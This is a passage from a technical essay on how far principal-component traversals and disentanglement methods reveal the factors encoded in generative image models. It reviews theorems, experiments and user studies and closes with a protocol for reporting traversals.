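The 36-degree figure is only a rough guide, because with 1,000 codes the variances are uncertain by more than the gap between them. The problem also affects real models such as the StyleGAN2 face model. The shares of variance that Härkönen and colleagues reported for it imply that neighbouring components between the 101st and the 400th differ in variance by less than 1 percent on average, so their directions are uncertain by several degrees even with a million codes.

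More samples help when eigenvalues are nearly equal, but they do not make the axes correct. In the example with correlated age and glasses, the eigenvalues were far apart, at 1.6 and 0.4, and PCA still returned two mixtures of age and glasses.

The components also depend on the scale of each coordinate, so two models can produce identical images and have different principal components. Suppose the same model stored the size of the glasses as a number three times as large, and its next layer divided that number by three. Every image would stay the same, but the covariance matrix would become [[1, 1.8], [1.8, 9]]. A step along the original first component changed age and glasses equally. In the original units, a step along the new one would change the glasses about 1.55 times as much as age.

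### The impossibility argument

A cleverer method might avoid these weaknesses. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the factors from images alone without further assumptions. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Images come from two or more factors z₁, …, z_d, which vary independently.
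2. The method sees the images but not the factors.
3. There is a one-to-one map f for which ẑ = f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although changing any single entry of z changes every entry of ẑ.
4. A second generator, which undoes f and then applies the original generator, makes the same images from ẑ with the same probabilities.
5. The images therefore give no reason to prefer z to ẑ. A representation that separates the entries of z mixes those of ẑ, and the reverse.

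For Gaussian factors, step 3 needs only a rotation. Let z₁ be age and z₂ the size of the glasses, both independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They are also Gaussian, so they are independent. Someone who believed that faces vary in "age plus glasses" and "age minus glasses" would therefore predict exactly the same collection of photographs as someone who believed that they vary in age and glasses.

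For factors that aren't Gaussian, the proof converts each one to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates, and converts back. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) in place. Raising only the first factor to 0.84 gives (0.99, 0) on the Gaussian scale. The rotation turns this into (0.70, −0.70), which converts back to (0.76, 0.24). Changing one factor has changed both new variables, even though they are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

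The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real images may have a structure that favours one solution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats the point. The theorem rules out success without assumptions about both the method and the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 VAEs, using six training objectives, six settings of each, seven image datasets with known factors and 50 random seeds. The choice of objective explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and setting together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify good runs without labels. The experiment shows that the methods of the time could not reliably find the factors unaided. It does not confirm the theorem, because the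 seed can matter when training gets stuck as well as when the images do not determine the axes.

### What independence adds to PCA

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic case in which extra assumptions fix the axes. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture x = Js of independent sources s, where J is an invertible matrix and at most one source is Gaussian. These assumptions determine the sources up to order and scale (Cunningham, 2026, *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*).

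PCA can serve as the first step of ICA. It finds uncorrelated coordinates, and dividing each by its standard deviation gives them all variance 1. Rotating these coordinates in any way keeps them uncorrelated with variance 1, so the right rotation can't be identified from covariance. ICA selects the rotation that makes the coordinates independent.

Suppose two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the data sit at the four corners of a square. Rotating by 45 degrees moves the corners to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because if the first is √2, the second must be 0. Only the original axes, or the same axes swapped or reversed, give independent coordinates. Two Gaussian sources would instead form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the data could not identify the original axes.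 A single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones doesn't cause this problem, because there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with.

The near-independence of the principal coordinates in GANSpace's face model is weak evidence that the principal axes are special. Each coordinate also nearly follows a bell curve, so rotated axes would look almost as independent once the coordinates were scaled to equal variance. For the same reason, ICA would have little basis for choosing axes from these codes.

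The impossibility theorem does not apply to ICA, because ICA assumes that the mixture is linear. This assumption rules out the percentile warp, which is nonlinear. An image generator is also nonlinear, so the ambiguity returns.

### Why variational autoencoders line up with PCA

Despite the theorem, VAEs often learn codes whose individual entries control recognisable factors. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced this to the noise the encoder adds to each code. The encoder sets a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, so the noise can be wider along one axis than another but cannot stretch along a diagonal.

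Their example is a linear decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three numbers:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise with variance p on x and q on y causes an expected squared error of 50p + 3q, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. Training also penalises codes that are too precise. In simplified form, this penalty fixes the product pq. With pq = 1, the smallest expected squared error is 2√150, or about 24.5. The encoder reaches it by putting less noise on x, which affects the output more than y does.

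If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the decoder reconstructs every image exactly as before when there is no noise. With noise, the error is 30.5p + 22.5q, which cannot fall below 52.4. Both axes now affect the error about equally, so favouring one of them reduces it only slightly.

The best rotation for this decoder is about 5 degrees from the original position and gives an error of 23.2. It makes the two columns of the decoder matrix, which were (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1) before the rotation, perpendicular. This minimizes the error because, with the best noise levels, the remaining error is proportional to the product of the column lengths. Rotation does not change the area of the parallelogram that the columns span, and for a given area the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides meet at a right angle.

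If the decoder's columns are perpendicular, the latent axes are its right singular vectors. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) notes that in a linear VAE, these axes correspond to the principal components of the data if the eigenvalues are distinct. In a nonlinear VAE, the same pressure toward perpendicular columns acts on the decoder's Jacobian at each code, so the result resembles local PCA. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) derives the same tendency from the best choice of noise covariance.

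Rolínek and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the encoder produce noise at any angle. They used a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the penalty that keeps codes close to the prior. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes with known factors, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The distance from perpendicular columns rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder.

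The alignment is real, but the axes it produces need not match the factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that VAEs do well on standard test datasets because the factors there happen to line up with the local principal components. They altered every image slightly, preserving all the factors but changing the local directions of greatest variance. The VAEs' scores dropped drastically, while a method that learns from the order of images in time did as well as before.

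*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports a related failure on a small ICA problem. Training with the standard objective produced components that were closer to perpendicular than the true ones. With β = 5, training removed one component and made the other two perpendicular, even though it started from the correct answer.

### Defining factors by their effects

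Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turn this accidental preference into a definition. For them, factors need not be statistically independent. What makes them separate is that each one changes the image in its own direction. If f is the map from factors to images, then

(∂f/∂z_i)ᵀ(∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for all i ≠ j, at every z.

The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular everywhere, which rules out many rotations of the factors. If the columns are (3, 0) and (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation turns them into (3, 1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2, which are not perpendicular. But if both columns have the same length, every rotation keeps them perpendicular, so the axes are ambiguous, as they are when eigenvalues are equal.

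Their second assumption deals with that case by requiring that every combination of factor values be possible, so that the permitted codes fill a box once each factor has a suitable scale. Rotating a square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate allows only a middle value of the other.

A ball on a rectangular field illustrates both assumptions. Its position can be described by x and y or by distance and angle from a fixed point, and both descriptions have perpendicular columns. Only x and y can occur in every combination, because the largest distances occur only at angles that point towards the corners.

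The theorem is that these assumptions determine the factors up to their order and a rescaling of each, even if the factors are correlated. The proof compares two maps, f and g, that both satisfy the assumptions and produce the same images:

1. The map h = f⁻¹∘g converts one set of factors into the other. Its Jacobian has the form D₁RD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection).
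2. Rescaling turns both sets of codes into cubes. Because h is smooth and invertible up to the boundary, it sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. Along an edge, this forces R to do nothing but reorder the axes and flip signs. At a corner, R therefore stays constant when any one factor varies alone.
4. A further condition extends this to several factors varying together, so R is constant throughout the cube. The two sets of factors then differ only in order, sign and scale.

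The condition in step 4 requires that if R does not change, to any order of derivative, when the factors vary one at a time, it also does not change when they vary jointly. Simon and colleagues defend it by arguing that a purely joint effect would belong to no individual factor. But the condition applies to pairs of maps, so nobody can check it by inspecting one generator, and without it this proof would hold only along the edges of the cube. The proof also requires f to be analytic, meaning that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. Networks with piecewise linear activations, which are common in image generators, are not analytic.

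The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge, because Locatello and colleagues allowed arbitrary generators and asked for the kind of added assumptions the theorem makes. The new theorem shows which assumptions would be enough.

#### The experiments

To test the theorem, Simon and colleagues generated points from 3, 6 or 9 known factors, which were either independent or strongly dependent. They mixed the factors with smooth maps whose Jacobians had perpendicular columns. They then trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that calculate exact probabilities, with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular Jacobian columns. They ran each configuration 30 times, for a total of 720 runs.

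All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With it, recovery was often nearly perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. For six independent factors, Simon and colleagues also trained two kinds of VAE. They matched each recovered coordinate to a true factor and averaged the correlations:

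| | Average correlation | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| VAE that also penalises dependence (β-TCVAE) | 0.89 | 0.33 |

This is good evidence that the penalty works when the assumptions hold, since the experimenters built the data to satisfy them. Results were worse with nine factors. Some runs folded the latent space onto itself, so Simon and colleagues added a loss at the boundary to prevent this, which uses some prior knowledge of the permitted region. The penalty needs the full Jacobian at every training step, which they consider too much computation for images.

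Their image experiments therefore did the opposite and removed a β-VAE's preference for perpendicular columns by giving its encoder a more flexible form of noise. The mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, a collection of simple rendered scenes. This agrees with the earlier test by Rolínek and colleagues. However, Zietlow and colleagues found the factors in these same two collections to be conveniently aligned, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

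### Do human concepts meet the assumptions?

In a picture with four pixels, two of a face and two of the wall behind it, suppose brighter lighting changes the pixels by (1, 1, 1, 1) and lighter skin changes them by (1, 1, 0, 0). The inner product of these changes is 2 and the angle between them is 45 degrees, so lighting and skin tone fail the test, although most people would call them separate factors. The brightness of the face and the brightness of the wall would pass.

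Many other pairs of changes are closer to perpendicular. Closing the eyes and repainting the wall affect different pixels, so their inner product is zero. Two unrelated changes spread over thousands of pixels will often be nearly perpendicular too, because positive and negative products cancel. But the theorem requires exactly perpendicular columns, and Simon and colleagues do not prove that nearly perpendicular ones give nearly the right factors.

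The angle also depends on how the image is stored, which makes it hard to regard the resulting "true factors" as facts about faces. For example, changes of (1, 1) and (1, −1) to two pixels are perpendicular. If the file format doubles the scale of the first pixel, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which meet at 53 degrees. A perceptual distance such as LPIPS would give different angles again.

Simon and colleagues reply that perpendicular effects are a criterion for what counts as a factor, rather than a claim to verify in each data set. This position is consistent, but it means the theorem recovers factors in their sense, which may not be the ones people have names for.

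People can also name more than one set of axes for the same images. In *PCAAE*, Pham, Ladjal and Newson (2020) generated ellipses from three numbers, the two axis lengths and a rotation angle. Their autoencoder, which learns one uncorrelated coordinate at a time, found coordinates that correlated with the ellipse's area (0.97), the ratio of its vertical and horizontal diameters (0.72), and the ratio of its two diagonal diameters (0.61). These properties describe an ellipse as sensibly as the original three numbers do, but a benchmark based only on the original numbers would have marked the autoencoder's coordinates as entangled.

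The requirement that all combinations be possible is easier to accept for some factors than for others. Head pose and lighting plausibly meet it. Correlated factors can also meet it, however strong the correlation, as long as every combination has some chance of occurring. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated, although a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

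The map from properties to images is not invertible if the properties include both hair colour and baldness. On a completely bald head, changing the hair colour changes no pixels, so the hair-colour column of the Jacobian is zero. Wearing glasses is a yes-or-no property, so the map has no derivative with respect to it. Some combinations of properties may exist in the world but not in the model, such as the masculine child that the StyleGAN2 face model did not render.

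The permitted region determines which factors are true. If a fence confines the ball to a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2 metres from a post, every combination of distance and angle is possible but some combinations of x and y are not, so the true factors are now distance and angle. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the size of each coordinate's effect must not depend on the other coordinates. Distance and angle fail this test on both fields, because a turn of one degree moves a distant ball further than a near one. The two definitions therefore disagree about the quarter ring, even though nothing about the data is in doubt.

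### Axes around a single point

Cunningham asks for less. Instead of one set of factors for the whole space, Riemannian ICA looks for independent directions around a single data point. It takes two inputs, the probability density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring distances near each point. The method then works in four steps:

1. Choose a base point x₀.
2. Describe each nearby point by the direction and length of the shortest path to it from x₀. This gives a set of coordinates s, except that their axes can still be rotated.
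3. Compute the matrix of second derivatives of the log density with respect to s, at x₀.
4. Rotate the axes until this matrix is diagonal.

The last step rests on a simple fact. If the coordinates are independent, the density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. Differentiating such a sum with respect to two different coordinates gives zero. A diagonal matrix is therefore necessary for independence, but it is not sufficient, because it tests only second derivatives at one point. On a curved space, the matrix is

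D = ∇² log ρ − Ric/3,

where ρ is the density measured relative to the metric's own volume and Ric, the Ricci curvature, corrects for how the space bends.

In a flat space with Gaussian data, the curvature term vanishes and D = −C⁻¹. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix C, so Riemannian ICA returns the principal components. Like PCA, it would mix age and glasses when they are correlated, and it does not determine unique axes among directions with equal eigenvalues.

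Cunningham tested the method on data with known sources in four kinds of space, with 32 dimensions, or 36 for the matrices. Each data set appeared in two coordinate systems, to see whether the way of writing the data affected the result. The comparison methods were FastICA, a standard linear version, and a nonlinear ICA restricted to maps that preserve angles. These are the average correlations with the true sources in the two systems:

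| Space | Riemannian ICA | FastICA | Nonlinear ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.81 |
| Hyperbolic space | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.90 |
| Torus | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.54 | 0.89, 0.35 |
| Positive-definite matrices | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.38 | 0.85, 0.51 |

Riemannian ICA's perfect scores confirm the mathematics more than they show a practical advantage. The method received the true metric and density, while the others had to work from the samples, and Cunningham generated the data by the same construction that the method inverts. Riemannian ICA does improve on PCA, whose components change when someone rescales an axis, because its results don't depend on the coordinate system. But this requires supplying a metric that changes along with the coordinates.

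Recovery failed when the eigenvalues of D were very close together, and when samples lay so far from the base point that the shortest path no longer identified them uniquely. Cunningham has not applied the method to an image generator. The method needs a formula for the density, which a GAN does not provide. If the metric comes from a pretrained network, the method also needs third derivatives through that network, which take too much computation for typical models.

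## What a traversal shows about a model and what it misses

Most people who run a traversal are not looking for a model's one true set of axes. They move a face along a direction, see the head turn, and conclude that the model represents head pose along that direction. They can be right even if many other sets of axes would describe the faces equally well. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

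1. The direction comes from the model, and not from the choice of sample or from an outside encoder.
2. The images along it differ in the named factor and in little else.
3. The same change happens from other starting codes.
4. Therefore, the model represents that factor along this direction.

A single row of images gives some evidence for the second premise, at one starting code, and none for the other two.

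### Objections and tests

A component may be specific to the sample it was computed from. Researchers can test this by recomputing the components from a fresh sample and measuring the angle between the old and new directions. They can also repeat the traversal with random directions of equal variance, a stricter form of the control that Härkönen and colleagues ran with images of cats. If the vectors come from an outside encoder such as CLIP, a direction that disappears with a different encoder probably comes from the encoder.

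Side effects are easy to miss by eye, because a viewer watching a head turn may not notice the hair getting lighter. They should therefore be measured along with the intended change. TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel (2025) measured both in *Language-Guided Trajectory Traversal in Disentangled Stable Diffusion Latent Space*, using a diffusion model fine-tuned on chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. Their paths come from prompts instead of PCA. To add a pacemaker, for example, they start with the prompt for a normal X-ray and switch partway through denoising to one that mentions support devices.

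They then counted how often a classifier for an attribute reacted more strongly to the edit meant for that attribute than to edits meant for others. On the X-rays, the share was 89 percent for support devices and 78 percent for fluid around the lungs. For marks and objects on the skin images, it ranged from 59 to 99 percent. The score doesn't show how much stronger the reaction was. The X-ray test had only two attributes, and the classifier for fluid was right only 80 percent of the time.

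It is easier to test whether a change carries over to other starting codes. Researchers can draw codes at random and count the failures, such as the children's faces on which the wrinkles edit had no real effect. This takes more codes than a typical figure has room for. If an edit works on all 20 randomly drawn codes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

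Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on what "represents" means. Suppose the age of a face equals w₁ + w₂, where the two entries are independent and have equal variance. Increasing w₁ makes every face older, whatever the starting code, and changes nothing else. But w₁ accounts for only half of the variance in age (a correlation of 0.71), because w₂ affects age equally. The traversal therefore shows that w₁ controls age, but not that someone could tell a face's age from w₁ alone. To test that, researchers would have to generate random images, measure the age in each one independently, and correlate it with w₁.

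### A shape model with known parameters

In *BladeSDF*, Nair, Ravi and colleagues (2026) could compare principal components with known factors, because ten design parameters determine each of their synthetic turbine blades. Their model generates blades instead of pictures. Its decoder takes a code of 256 numbers and a point in space, and returns the point's distance from the blade's surface, which is negative if the point is inside the blade. They trained the model on 222 blades, fitted codes to 300 new ones, and ran PCA on those codes.

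Nair and colleagues report that the first component follows a taper ratio, K₁, and the second a chord ratio, K₃, which compares the chord length of the blade's top surface with that of its bottom surface. As the first coordinate rises, K₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the blades change from tapered to nearly prismatic. As the second rises, K₃ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. They call the first component "strongly correlated" with K₁ but give no correlation coefficient for either component.

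Nair and colleagues' evidence is three blades per component, arranged by coordinate. Three unrelated numbers are in rising or falling order a third of the time. These trios also span the whole permitted range of the ratio, which makes chance less likely, but someone choosing three blades out of 300 could find such a trio even if the correlation were weak. It is also unclear which parameter the first component follows, because they define K₁ as a ratio of large diameters when they describe the data and as a ratio of small diameters when they interpret the component.

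The coefficients matter because PCA on so few codes is noisy. For 300 isotropic random codes with 256 entries, the first component has about 3.7 times the average variance by chance. A strong correlation with a design parameter would rule out chance as the explanation.

The blades in each trio are existing designs, so they differ in their other principal coordinates too. The comparison tests whether taper can be read from a coordinate, but it doesn't show what happens when only that coordinate changes. Nair and colleagues already have the data for a fuller test. They could correlate each component with all ten parameters across the 300 blades, where most unrelated pairs would have correlations within about 0.11 of zero. They could then decode blades along a straight line in the latent space and measure their taper.

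### Genes as an outside check

Liu and colleagues, who associated directions in StyleGAN's latent space with genetic variants, first tested their method on data with a known answer. They used independent components rather than principal components as the directions, as they did in all their work except the pig study.

A program drew 25,551 cross-sections of maize roots, one for every combination of 501 values for the share of air space and 51 values for the size of the large water vessels. Liu and colleagues randomly changed the brightness and contrast of each picture to imitate differences in lighting. They then used real maize genomes, choosing variants from one half of the list of variants to influence air space and from the other half to influence vessel size. They gave each of 2,279 simulated plants the picture that matched its genes.

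The association tests identified the correct genomic regions for both traits. Traversals along the associated directions changed the matching part of the root, although the change in vessel size was subtle. The experiment directly tested both reading and control, because the experimenters decided what the correct answer was. The case was favourable, though, because there were two heritable factors and they occurred in every combination.

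Real animals provide a similar check when earlier work has already explained a trait. In pigeons, a known mutation in the gene SLC2A11B reduces yellow pigment and turns the iris white. Liu and colleagues found a direction associated with this mutation, and a traversal along it gradually changed irises from white to yellow or orange. The factor's name is therefore based on genetic evidence as well as someone's impression of the images.

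Traversals of retinal images are harder to interpret. Earlier studies had linked a region of the genome, OCA2-HERC2, to both pigmentation and the complexity of the retina's blood vessels, without explaining why. Along the direction that Liu and colleagues examined, the retina became lighter and the vessels stood out more clearly, so they also looked wider and more complex. This suggests that the region may affect how well a camera picks up the vessels, and not only the vessels themselves. The traversal cannot show whether this is the explanation, because a generator would produce the same row of images if people with lighter retinas really had more complex vessels. An imaging method insensitive to pigment could separate the two explanations.

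### Turning a CLIP component back into pictures

A component can also separate two groups of images even when no one can see what it encodes. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) ran PCA on the CLIP features of a collection of paintings, some by people and some by image generators. The two groups largely separated along the first two components, although the PCA used no information about which paintings were generated. Asperti notes that these components are specific to this collection and are not general axes of CLIP.

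CLIP cannot turn features back into pictures, so Asperti used an optimiser to search for small pixel changes that would raise an AI-generated painting's coordinate on the first component. The optimiser limited the change to each pixel and penalised speckled noise.

Four example paintings moved by 0.21 to 0.40 along the first component, a large shift given that their starting coordinates ranged from −0.45 to 0.03. No pixel changed by more than 5 percent of its full range, and the paintings looked almost the same. In a GAN, each code gives one image, so a row of images along a direction shows what that direction does. In CLIP, many images share a coordinate, and the optimiser finds one that satisfies the limits on pixel changes. Different limits would give different pictures. A large move in CLIP's features need not correspond to a change that people can see, which matters for methods that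 take their components from CLIP.

Asperti also tried to identify the component by elimination. The two groups stayed mostly separate when Asperti removed colour from the paintings or shrank them to a third of their width and enlarged them again. A classifier using the full CLIP features was right 94 percent of the time on crops whose sides were 40 percent of the length of the painting's shorter side, but only 52 percent of the time on crops a quarter of that size. Colour, very fine detail and overall composition therefore do not explain most of the difference.

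Scattering coefficients, which record the strength of edges and textures at several scales and how those scales relate, described the first component best. A small network predicted about 60 percent of the component's variance from them. But when Asperti altered paintings to raise the coordinate predicted from these coefficients, their actual coordinate rose by only about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.079 when the optimiser worked through CLIP itself. What the component encodes is therefore still only partly explained. The result also shows that a description can predict a component fairly well but give little control over it, which is the reverse of the age example.

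### Can people judge a direction by eye?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of testing whether people understand a model's coordinates. In the first, which is interactive, a participant sees a target image and a slider for every coordinate, and moves the sliders until the generated image matches the target. In the second, the participant looks at fixed pictures showing what one coordinate does, then judges whether a new image has a low, medium or high value on it. In one version of this second task, these pictures are five traversals of seven images each.

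The models generated either simple shapes or curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. Each had five coordinates. For one model, these were the true factors, such as size and horizontal position. The others were a VAE and a plain autoencoder, whose coordinates were heavily entangled. Fifteen people did each task with each collection. These are the shares of interactive tasks that they completed:

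| | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

The fixed pictures did not clearly distinguish the models. Ross and colleagues used a very strict significance threshold, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence. There is stronger evidence from the test that used grouped examples instead of traversals as the fixed pictures, where people scored higher on the autoencoder's curves (81 percent) than on those with the true factors (65 percent). Participants who talked through their reasoning said they matched pictures without working out what the coordinate did.

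People also struggled to judge some clear factors for reasons unrelated to entanglement. A shape rotated by almost a full turn looks like one that has barely rotated, so "low" and "high" rotation were nearly indistinguishable. The layout of the row also mattered. In horizontal rows, people judged vertical position almost perfectly but had trouble with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row.

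People can finish the interactive task without understanding the sliders. The display showed the match between the two images as a percentage, and participants facing an entangled model often moved one slider at a time until the percentage stopped rising. Ross and colleagues also used simple pictures and tested the models' own coordinates, not principal components.

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) tested principal components with the percentage removed. In the study, 138 people tried to recreate faces using sliders for the top components of a StyleGAN2 model. Each person worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with a strip of five preview images on each slider. Each strip is a small traversal that updates whenever another slider moves.

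Each additional plain slider raised the number of interactions by an estimated 19 percent, while the fitted model implies about 7 percent for sliders with previews. People also rated individual sliders as harder to interpret when there were more of them. The number of sliders may not be the only reason, because each new slider controlled a lower-ranked component. The tasks always came in order of increasing difficulty, so practice and tiredness may also have affected the results.

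With plain sliders, people usually started at the top and tried one after another, and their first moves often took them further from the target. With previews, they chose sliders more selectively and overshot less often, but they were not significantly faster or more accurate, and they did not rate the sliders as significantly easier to interpret. The previews took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update, which may have hidden a gain in speed.

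In the study by Dang and colleagues, 35 percent of the 78 people who suggested improvements asked for labels on the sliders. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews help people use a direction but do not necessarily enable them to explain it. The students in the LatentGandr study had a similar experience with sliders. Being able to steer with a direction is therefore weak evidence that its name is accurate. Dang and colleagues did not include random directions, so their results also do not show whether principal components are easier to use than other directions.

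### What a traversal leaves out

A factor with little variance may be invisible in a traversal even if PCA finds it. If a component has a ten-thousandth of the first component's variance, its standard deviation is a hundredth as large, and a row from −2 to 2 standard deviations may look like the same picture repeated. Liu and colleagues note that traversals along components with very small variance barely change the image. Extending the range could reveal the effect but would also take the codes further from those the model normally uses. Rare features such as closed eyes are easy to miss because they also account for little variance.

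A single straight direction poorly represents a feature with separate categories, such as which digit an image shows. Suppose a model generates the ten digits equally often, and the codes for each digit form a cluster equally far from all the others. The differences between the clusters then fill nine dimensions with equal variance in every direction. PCA has no basis for choosing particular axes within those dimensions, and no single component captures which digit appears. Moving along one component makes some digits more likely and others less likely.

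Ross and colleagues asked people to label the coordinates of a VAE trained on handwritten digits, and some of the labels were "3-5-6" and "6-7". Another model, trained to set the digit with a separate ten-way switch, was much easier to use. People completed 73 percent of the tasks with it, compared with 38 percent with a plain autoencoder.

No traversal can show an image that the generator never produces. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps by using an object-recognition network to compare the contents of training photographs and generated images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced fewer people, cars and fences than the photographs contained. They also had GANs reconstruct individual photographs to see which objects disappeared. Someone who looked only at traversals of the church model might notice that people rarely appear,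 but could not tell whether the model had dropped them or they were also rare in the photographs.

The training images also limit what a traversal can show. When Liu and colleagues trained a rice model only on pictures from one stage of growth, before the plants visibly wilted, it missed genetic variants related to drought. A model trained on pictures from all 22 stages found signs of drought stress in the early pictures as well. The first result shows that the model had not learned to separate those signs, but it is weak evidence about whether they were present in the early pictures.

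Finally, a traversal does not show how the network computes a change. Suppose one generator has a single internal unit that sets the thickness of a pair of glasses to 2w, and another has two units that each contribute w. Every traversal looks the same in both generators. Switching off one unit removes the glasses in the first generator but leaves them half as thick in the second. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the internal activations to tell the generators apart. Layer-wise edits show which layers a change enters at, but not which units produce it or how those units combine.

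### Choosing and naming the rows

Readers usually see only the rows that a researcher chose to print. Suppose an edit works cleanly from only 30 percent of starting codes. Someone who tries 20 codes has an 89 percent chance of finding at least four clean rows, enough to fill a figure. The problem is worse when the researcher also chose the direction after inspecting thousands of combinations of components and layers.

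Comparing the examples with the whole collection shows how typical they are. The four paintings that Asperti used as examples moved at least 0.21 along the first component, while the average in a later run over the whole collection was 0.079. The two runs may have used different settings, so the gap is not necessarily due to the choice of examples, but a reader who saw only the examples would expect effects much larger than the average.

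Naming a direction can also introduce error. In the study of handwritten digits, everyone who labelled the ten-way switch gave it a similar name, such as "number" or "digit", and several people agreed that one of the sliders rotated or slanted the digit. But the labels for another slider of the same model included "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". If only one person had named that slider, a reader would not have known that others saw it differently. The layout can also influence the name. Dang and colleagues point out that people tend to see the middle of a slider as the typical value, so a row of faces may make the starting face look normal and the ends look like deviations from it.

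A vision-language model can label far more rows than a person can, and Skierś and colleagues used one to label the main difference between pairs of images. But these models learn from captioned pictures in which properties occur together, so they may name a familiar property instead of the one that changed. Some also use CLIP or a similar encoder, and Asperti's results suggest that these encoders can respond to changes people barely notice. If several models learned from similar data, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

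A blind matching test can check a direction's name, whether a person or a model chose it. The namer first sees some of the direction's rows. Others then see new rows from five directions, including the named one, and pick the direction that fits the name. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A high score shows that the name distinguishes this direction from the other four, but it doesn't reveal side effects that the name leaves out.

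### A short protocol for reporting a traversal

1. **Source of the direction.** State the model, the layer or denoising step, the number of vectors and how they were sampled. Recompute the component from a second sample and report the angle between the two versions.
2. **Size of the move.** Give the component's rank and explained variance, the slider's unit and range, and the layers that receive the edit.
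3. **Search.** Say how many directions and layer ranges someone inspected before choosing this one.
4. **Starting codes.** Decide on the number in advance, draw them at random, and print all the rows or a random selection. Report how many failed, and by what standard.
5. **Control.** Show the same starting codes moved along random directions with the same variance.
6. **Effects.** Measure the named factor and several others at every step. A map of how much each pixel varies along the row, such as Liu and colleagues provide, can expose changes in places where nobody was looking.
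7. **Name.** Say who or what chose it, how many rows they saw, and how well others matched it to new rows.
8. **Claim.** Write "moving along this direction changes head pose in these images" if that is what the tests covered. To claim that the coordinate measures head pose, add the correlation across random images. To claim that the network uses the direction internally, add an experiment on its activations.
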